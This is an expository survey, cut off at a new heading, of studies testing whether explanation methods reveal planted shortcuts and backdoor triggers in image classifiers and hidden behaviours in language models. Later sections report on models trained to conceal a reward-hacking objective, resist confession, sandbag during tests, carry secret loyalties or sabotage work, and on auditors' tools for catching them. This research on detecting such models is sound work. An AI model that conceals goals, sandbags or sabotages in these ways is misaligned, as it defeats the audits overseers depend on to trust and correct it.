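The study covered three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of growth, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, the researchers planted a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as a non-visible one.

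The researchers trained small networks and larger ResNet-50 networks, five for each condition, with different random starting values. They classed models as reliant if their spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They explained both kinds of model with four attribution methods: gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image (50 here), each with different random noise.

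### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Let $G$ be the ideal map, which marks only the planted signal, and let $R$ and $N$ be the maps a method produces for a reliant model and a normal model. A plus sign means the image contains the signal. The researchers compare pairs of maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

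| Measure | Maps compared | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | $R^+$ and $G$ | Low: the method fails to show the signal |
| Unknown signal | $R$ and $N$ | High: the reliant model's maps look normal |
| False alarm | $N^+$ and $R^+$ | High: the normal model seems to use the signal |
| False alarm against the ideal map | $N^+$ and $G$ | High: the normal model seems to use the signal |

The unknown-signal measure uses unmarked images because an inspector who does not know about the tag may look only at untagged images. The results for hand X-rays follow.

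| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
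| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that scale, all four methods showed the tag at least moderately well when the model relied on it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. Maps from normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to a map that would be correct only if the model relied on the tag. For the dog breeds, gradient maps from normal models were closer to that map (0.76) than those from reliant models were (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on it, as Clark and colleagues also found with watermarks on images of cats and dogs.

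The methods missed the blur even when the researchers knew it was there. The known-signal score was at most 0.21 for hand X-rays and 0.35 for any task. But a table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays, using a measure called "SISM-GT" that the paper does not define. If SISM-GT is the same comparison with the ideal map, the two tables contradict each other.

Guided backpropagation scored highest on all four tag measures, although a high score is good on only one of them. A likely reason, given in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), is that the method partly reconstructs the input image, so a tag with sharp edges would appear in the map whether or not the model uses it.

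### Concepts and training examples

TCAV tests only the concepts that an analyst supplies. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the researchers added the planted signals as further concepts. When they tested for these signals by name, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, the scores of reliant and normal models did not differ significantly, so these tests would not have alerted an inspector who had not thought of the tag. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution methods.

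Software can also propose the concepts. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and tests the segments as concepts. The researchers found that its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The researchers ranked training images by influence, using a linear model that imitated each network in place of the network itself. When the test image contained a planted signal, models that relied on that signal had more images containing it among the top-ranked training images than models that did not. This worked for all three signals, including the blur, but the inspector has to choose a test image that contains the signal and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

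A common quality check on such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image, with a high share taken as a good sign. This share rose in reliant models, plausibly because every marked training image belongs to one class. The check might therefore lead an inspector to trust a reliant model more than a normal one.

### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows median ratings.

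| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: reliant model | Told: normal model | Told: reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the reliant model conclusively. Among informed participants, only those who used TCAV rejected it.

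Among uninformed participants, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the predictions-only condition were statistically significant. Influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they did not help people tell the two models apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the reliant model's median was one point below the normal model's among both informed and uninformed participants. For TCAV, telling people about possible spurious signals lowered both models' medians by a point, which brought the reliant model below the middle of the scale but did not widen the gap. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether the warning also improved people's judgement.

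Asking people to rate whether a model is fit for deployment is also an indirect way to measure whether they found the shortcut. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

### How much two ordinary models differ

The unknown-signal measure is central to the claim that attribution maps would not alert an uninformed inspector. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. So the maps of reliant and normal models looked rather different, even on images without a tag.

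Whether that difference is a warning depends on how much the maps of two normal models differ. If they also score about 0.37, the planted tag has made no detectable difference. If they score 0.80, 0.37 is a strong sign that something is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, so they could have made this comparison, but they do not report one. Instead, they calibrate their scale with pairs of random images, which shows how much unrelated pictures differ rather than how much the maps of two normal models do.

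Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured that disagreement by training two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ordinary photographs and comparing their explanations of the same test images. The average similarity was 0.163 for gradients, 0.270 for integrated gradients and 0.872 for Grad-CAM, so each method needs its own baseline. With gradients, a score of 0.37 between a reliant and a normal model would look unremarkable. These figures are not a fair baseline for the X-ray study, though, because the images differ and two networks trained on the same data would probably agree more.

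The choice of similarity measure matters too. Although the Grad-CAM maps had a similarity of 0.872, the 500 most important pixels in the two maps had an average overlap of only 0.110, where 1 is a perfect match. Ye and Farnia attribute the high similarity to the maps' block-like patterns.

Ordinary models also commonly disagree in medical imaging. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks trained on different parts of a collection of eye images to diagnose glaucoma. For two of the four architectures, the median correlation between their saliency maps was generally between 0 and 0.25. Models trained on tables can disagree too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same table with different random seeds, and the order of importance was unstable for 23% of column pairs. Comparing whole regions may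 be more reliable than comparing single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* ranks image regions by their contribution and correlates the rankings between models, and most of these correlations stayed stable when the researchers retrained the models with new seeds.

Given the X-ray results, the maps may contain no sign of an unknown shortcut, or they may contain a sign that people and simple similarity scores do not detect.

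### Explainer Divergence Scores

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested the second possibility by replacing the human inspector with a trained detector. The detector receives an explanation and classifies it as coming from a reliant or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on models it has not encountered before. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, which means the detector found no usable information in the explanations.

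The idea comes from information theory. Let $P_R$ and $P_N$ be the distributions of explanations from reliant and normal models. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest average loss that any detector can achieve, measured in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_R, P_N).$$

Here $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The researchers report accuracy instead because real detectors rarely come close enough to the lowest possible loss. Both measures use the same units for heatmaps, training examples and concepts, so the methods can be compared. Adebayo and colleagues use a different kind of similarity for each.

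For each planted mark, the researchers trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks with different starting values. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The detector therefore had to learn differences that persist across many networks. This deals with the missing baseline, because ordinary variation between normal models does not help the detector tell the two kinds apart.

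They first tried the old and new measures on artificial explanations whose quality they knew. Ideal heatmaps highlighted the planted stripe for reliant models and the object for normal ones, while random heatmaps were pure noise. The old unknown-signal measure gave 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones, so it barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. The detector's accuracy was 0.823 with the ideal maps and 0.512 with the random ones. (Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity below 0.00023 between random images. The two teams probably scaled their maps differently, so their similarity scores are not comparable.)

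The researchers then tested real explanation methods on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The mark they planted in one class was a square, a stripe or random noise covering the whole image. The table gives the detector's accuracy on all images and, after the slash, on the hardest ones, which were unmarked images from other classes.

| Collection and mark | Integrated gradients | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
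|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the detector almost perfectly identified the models that relied on the planted shortcut, using heatmaps of unmarked images from unrelated classes. The researchers found no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could use. A planted shortcut can evidently change how a network processes unrelated images.

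This result is evidence against the claim that the explanations contain no information, but it does not give the engineer with the knee X-rays a usable tool. The detector learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labeled as reliant or normal, and the reliant ones all used the same kind of mark as the test networks. The engineer has one network and no labeled examples. The experiment does not show whether a detector trained on stripes would recognize reliance on a square. The detector may also respond to any lasting trace of training on marked images, even one that does not reflect the shortcut. The detector study is compatible with the human study because people failed to notice information that a classifier could extract after extensive training on known cases.

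### Other studies of people looking for shortcuts

Sixt and colleagues asked whether explanations help people more than looking at a model's predictions. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of one pair of legs. They planted links between the class and two other features: the animal's colour, mainly in pictures where the legs were ambiguous, and the shape of the animal's blocks. The network was 96.7% accurate and used both colour and block shape, but relied mostly on the legs.

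Participants watched tutorial videos and took comprehension tests, then decided which of five attributes were relevant to the network. One group used a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. A second group saw counterfactual pictures, which show how an animal would have to change for the network to change its answer. A third saw highlighted regions for concepts that software had discovered. The study collected 240 responses and analysed 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

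| Method | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid of predictions | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactual pictures | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Counterfactual pictures were not significantly better than the plain grid overall. They helped people find the planted colour bias but also led to more false alarms about the background. The generator had slightly altered the background colour along with the relevant features, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. Participants who were shown concepts did worse than random guessing. When an animal was highlighted, they could not tell whether its colour, shape or posture was the relevant feature. The task was still easier than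 the engineer's, because participants had a list of five attributes to consider.

Poor explanations can be worse than none. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study with 1,150 online participants, uninformative heatmaps used as a control made people less able to predict a classifier's decisions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, still concludes that heatmaps are valuable for detecting bias. It also warns that experts may stop searching once they have found one apparent problem, so they could miss a second planted signal.

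More recent work shows a similar risk with accurate but irrelevant information. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate, although predicting a pass for everyone would be 94.8% accurate. With the model's help, 83 people assessed eight candidates each. One group received only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about the model. A second group also received accuracy statistics, and a third received all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

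People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody worked out that the model used only those two features. Feature importance scores would have revealed this, but the researchers deliberately left them out. The study shows that extra detail can hide a bias, but it did not test whether attribution would expose one.

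*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about parole decisions. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control the bias, so the result is about how people use explanations about fairness and doesn't show whether a real method would have produced useful ones.

Some researchers try to narrow the inspector's search. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asks people to mark irrelevant concepts for removal from two interpretable image classifiers. The instructions describe the wolf-and-snow example, and the researchers added possible shortcuts to one model's list of concepts, so these participants resemble the informed group in the 2022 study. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* instead uses software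 to suggest possible shortcuts. The software extracts the sounds that explain a classifier's decisions, has several audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to find descriptions that recur. This method revealed that one classifier relied on laughter to recognise applause. The inspector does not have to think of laughter beforehand, but still has to judge whether it is a legitimate clue.

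### Training a model to give better-looking explanations

If a heatmap highlights a shortcut, a developer may retrain the model so that its heatmaps highlight the right object. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this also stops the model from relying on the shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. To measure robustness, they used test images in which the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten labels.

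During training, the researchers added a second term to the classification error, with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \cdot \text{guidance}.$$

They compared four kinds of guidance, each of which uses an outline of the clothing:

- Alignment rewards heatmaps that match the outline.
- Invariance penalises importance outside the outline.
- Sufficiency also trains the model on images in which everything except the clothing is blank.
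- Uncertainty trains the model to give no confident answer when the clothing is hidden.

Alignment and invariance act on the explanation, while sufficiency and uncertainty change the images the model learns from. Alignment and invariance increased the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ for each kind of guidance by its accuracy on the same test.

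They also measured reliance directly by showing the models only the clothing or only the shortcut. Sufficiency most consistently shifted the models' reliance towards the clothing, especially when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the rest of the image is blank.

When the patch matched the label in 95% of training images, combining all four kinds of guidance improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the patch and moved the heatmaps towards the clothing. But when the researchers removed pixels in order of importance and checked when the prediction changed, they found that the heatmaps had become less faithful. They interpret this as a sign that the heatmaps had moved further towards the clothing than the model's behaviour had. An inspector given such a model could see a convincing heatmap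 while the model still partly relies on the patch.

Guidance worked better with Attri-Net, which makes its diagnosis from the explanation map itself, so a tag missing from the map cannot affect the diagnosis through the map. An ordinary network does not compute its predictions from its heatmaps, so a developer who has improved the heatmaps still needs a counterfactual test to find out whether the shortcut affects the predictions.

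## People searching for planted triggers and a planted objective

To run a counterfactual test, an inspector needs a suspected feature to add or remove. In the experiments described so far, the inspector could have come across that feature in ordinary images, because many cat pictures had the watermark and many X-rays had the tag. But an experimenter or attacker can also tie a bias to a rare feature, called a trigger. The model then behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, in which case it gives a particular wrong answer. Security researchers call this a trojan or a backdoor.

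If none of the inspector's images contains the trigger, no attribution map can highlight it, because a map marks only what is in the picture. SHAP can give credit to a missing feature, as it did for the unmarked cat in the two-feature example, but there half of the training pictures had a watermark. If only one in 1,000 had it, the missing watermark's contribution would shrink from −0.25 to

$$0.5 \times (0 - 0.001) = -0.0005,$$

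which nobody would notice. The training data do contain the trigger, but an engineer who receives only the finished model may never see them.

### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They did this by continuing its training on data in which a very small share of the images had a trigger and a false label. Afterwards, the network was 2.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. The success rate in the table is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the false class.

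| Kind of trigger | The four triggers | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | any image with the smiley becomes "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | any image in the elephant-skin style becomes "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object in the photograph | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | any image with a fork becomes "cicada" | 31–43% |

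Two of the patches and two of the styles each work on only one class of image. For example, the green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, and the training data also included correctly labeled images of other objects with the star. Casper and colleagues consider the natural objects perhaps the most realistic triggers, because a network can learn to associate forks with cicadas much as it learns to associate them with food.

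### Attribution maps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images with planted trigger patches, an advantage that a real inspector would lack. They used the ResNet50 and an older network, VGG19, and measured how closely each map correlated with an ideal map that marked only the patch. For comparison, they ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in a picture without using the network, so its maps contain no information about what the network has learned.

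Most of the 16 methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Five, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better on average. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and reruns the model, beat it consistently. A pasted patch suits occlusion because it is compact and fairly large. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together.

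The correlation also penalises a map that marks only part of the patch, even if the network uses only that part, so some methods may be better than their scores suggest. But the same penalty applies to the edge detector, which still matched most of the methods.

### Generating images that reveal a trigger

Feature synthesis does not need an image with the trigger, because it generates images from scratch. It starts from a random picture $x$ and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's score $f_k$ for a class $k$:

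$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big[f_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step, and $R$ is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that discourages pictures that look like noise. Saliency maps also use the derivative of $f_k$, but to mark pixels rather than change them. If the network has learned to label pictures of forks "cicada", the picture generated for "cicada" may develop prongs. It may also develop wings, since the network has learned what real cicadas look like, so a person has to work out which of these shapes doesn't belong.

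The seven existing methods that Casper and colleagues tested differ mainly in what they generate and how they keep it recognisable. Four are versions of feature visualisation, which generates a whole image. Each version pairs one of two ways of encoding the image (as a sum of waves or as the output of a small network) with one of two targets (the class score or internal units that raise it). Two other methods generate a patch that changes the network's classification when pasted into many different photographs. The adversarial patch method adjusts the patch's pixels directly, while robust feature-level adversaries adjust the internal values of an image generator. The seventh method, TABOR, works backwards from the false class to a trigger, and its inventors had used it successfully on triggers of only a few pixels.

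Casper and colleagues also developed two versions of robust feature-level adversaries, the method that had performed best. One retrains the image generator to produce many different patches quickly. The other, SNAFUE, uses synthetic patches to search a collection of 265,457 real images. It selects 300 that produce activations in the network similar to those of the synthetic patches, then keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the false class.

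### Which triggers people could name

The researchers hired 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100, one for each of the nine methods and one for all nine combined. For each trigger, participants looked at a set of generated images and chose which of eight options they resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

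| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation: waves, internal units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation: waves, class score | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation: small network, internal units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation: small network, class score | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
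| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| New: retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| New: SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine combined | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No single method helped people name more than half of the triggers, and the small advantage of combining all nine was not statistically significant. Results also varied widely between triggers. With adversarial patches, 90% of participants recognised the fork but only 1% recognised the apple, while with the retrained generator, 1% recognised the fork and 96% the apple. The main argument for using several methods is that an inspector cannot know in advance which one will work. But extra images can also make a trigger harder to recognise. Of the people who saw only the retrained generator's images, 86% recognised the donut, compared with 45% of those who saw images from all nine methods.

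Every method failed on the style triggers. TABOR's 27% is probably not a real success, since its images looked essentially like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others. The style triggers changed the network's answer in at least 82% of images and the natural objects in fewer than half, yet people found the natural objects far more often. How strongly a trigger affects the network is therefore a poor guide to how easily people can find it. A style has no outline to recognise, and neither did the blurred backgrounds that attribution methods missed in the 2022 study.

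The participants' task was also much easier than an inspector's. They chose from eight options, and the researchers had run each method on the class that the trigger produces. An inspector without this information might have to examine all 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. SNAFUE can also return only images from its collection. Even when the researchers added the four planted patches to that collection, SNAFUE ranked the right patch in its top ten for only two of them.

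Replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, did not work well. On the same multiple-choice test, CLIP's average confidence in the correct option ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the method.

### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four natural-object triggers that the researchers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to identify them by any means. This was harder than the survey because contestants had no list of options. Of the five entries, two identified all four triggers, two identified three and one identified only the spoon. Four entries identified the chair, although it changed the network's answer in just 17.6% of images.

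Both entries that named all four triggers compared the network with an ordinary one that had no triggers. One, TextCAVs, adapts TCAV so that the analyst can test a concept by typing its name instead of collecting pictures of it. It lists the concepts that affect a class in the network with triggers but not in the ordinary network. The other entry refined the retrained-generator method and chose among its patches partly by how differently the two networks responded to them. It also set a new record on the original 12 triggers, beating the 49% from the 2023 survey. Comparing the networks removes the problem of the cicada's wings, since both respond to wings but only the one with triggers responds to forks. An inspector can make this comparison only with access to a similar model known to be clean.

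Across the survey and the contest, at least one method helped people find each patch and natural-object trigger, but the style triggers remained hard to find. The competition's organisers suggest that current methods may be unable to display a style, or that people may be unable to recognise one when they see it.

### An objective planted in a language model

Feature synthesis does not transfer directly to language models. The formula relies on small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and words cannot be changed gradually. A language model also has no list of 1,000 classes to examine one by one. However, an inspector can talk to the model, and its answers may reveal what it learned.

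Researchers at Anthropic tested this kind of inspection in 2025 by planting an objective instead of a single trigger. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. If the reward model has a systematic bias, the language model can get high scores by catering to it, much as a classifier can gain accuracy from a shortcut. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the researchers trained a model to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model, and three detected the objective.

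People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeatable version in which AI agents replace the teams. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early guess and stopped looking elsewhere. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

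Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to form the idea that the model recommends bottled water too often, then checked it. The success rates may be too favourable, since the researchers developed the agents on the same game they used to test them. An outside inspector would also usually have no training data to search.

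### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single planted objective cannot show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 56 models in all.

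The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length, then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
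| The model writes the user's next message, with prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model has to continue a given opening, with prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an automated set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations. For models with the stronger training against confession, success was nearly 4 percentage points lower with the tools than without them.

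One of the behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest group of models, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can often name. Seeing features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. On this model, the agent succeeded 14 times with a tool that describes activations in plain language, and 15 times with each of two of the tools that use a helper model.

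Another behaviour works much like the rare triggers in the image classifier. The model gives only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the interpretability tools helped, likely because several of them record activations while the model answers 50 general questions. If no question comes from an Anthropic researcher, the activations may contain no trace of the behaviour, just as an attribution map contains no trace of a missing fork. A tool that has the model write the user's messages did help. Like feature synthesis, it made the model produce the missing trigger, in this case messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it then succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of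 the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. The 200-person study of dog-breed classifiers had already raised this problem for human inspectors. When the agent had the text-continuation tool but no helper model, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of its attempts. In other cases it misread what it found. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries of the test conversations described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

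Tools can also mislead. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, it often reported faults it did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. The success rate reflects such mistakes only indirectly because it does not penalise the nine or ten wrong guesses. The models may also be easier to inspect than models that acquire a fault gradually, since narrow additional training leaves recognisable traces in a network. Casper and colleagues made a similar point about the strength of planted triggers.

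Investigators can also compare a model with a clean one here, an approach that worked very well in the image competition. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two ways to do this and tests them on the same 56 models. One isolates the main change that the additional training made to the model's internal weights, and the other amplifies the differences between its outputs and those of a reference model.

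### Harmless models among the suspects

Including harmless models in an audit makes false alarms easier to measure. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, though the team could give them odd habits to confuse the auditors. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors correctly identified one of the two deceptive models, but they missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

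Linear probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations, were more effective than questioning the models. But harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, caused false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to trust. A probe raised a similar false alarm about the planted circle in skin images. When the auditors were also allowed to train the models further, they found the deceptive model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate how often such audits fail in general, because the study had so few models and only one team of auditors.

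Auditors who do not know what to look for face the same difficulty as the engineer with the knee X-rays. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the model's internals did not detect a planted loyalty until they knew whom it favoured, and even then detection rose only modestly.

An audit at Anthropic in January 2026 went better, but the task was easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade an audit, and added two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five correctly.

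The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the averages didn't show this because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

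## Concepts inside the classifier instead of pixels and words

Attribution maps and word highlights mark parts of an input, but the reader still has to work out which property those parts share. TCAV tests only concepts the analyst has already thought of. Several newer methods instead extract a list of concepts from the network's own activations. An inspector can then check the list for concepts that are irrelevant to the task.

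### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of activations, 4,096 of them in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly all entries are zero. The entries of the longer list are its features. As Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, the autoencoder computes features $a$ from the activations $x$ and then reconstructs the activations from the features:

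$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most values to zero. Training requires no concepts specified in advance. It adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to keep $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, while a penalty discourages using many features at once.

To see what the penalty does, suppose a layer has two activations but represents three concepts: "female" as the direction (1, 0), "hospital" as (0, 1) and "university" as (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal either 3 units of "female" plus 4 units of "hospital", or 5 units of "university" alone. If the penalty is the sum of the feature values, it is 7 for the combination and 5 for "university" alone, so training favours "university". Someone who looked only at the first activation would see a 3 and might wrongly conclude that the text was about a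 woman.

The features have no names at first, and the autoencoder Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 of them, too many for a person to name one by one. Instead, they give a language model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and ask what the activating phrases have in common. A typical answer would be "mentions of dogs". A label based on twenty phrases can be wrong, and Jiang and colleagues relabeled some features during their analyses.

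### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

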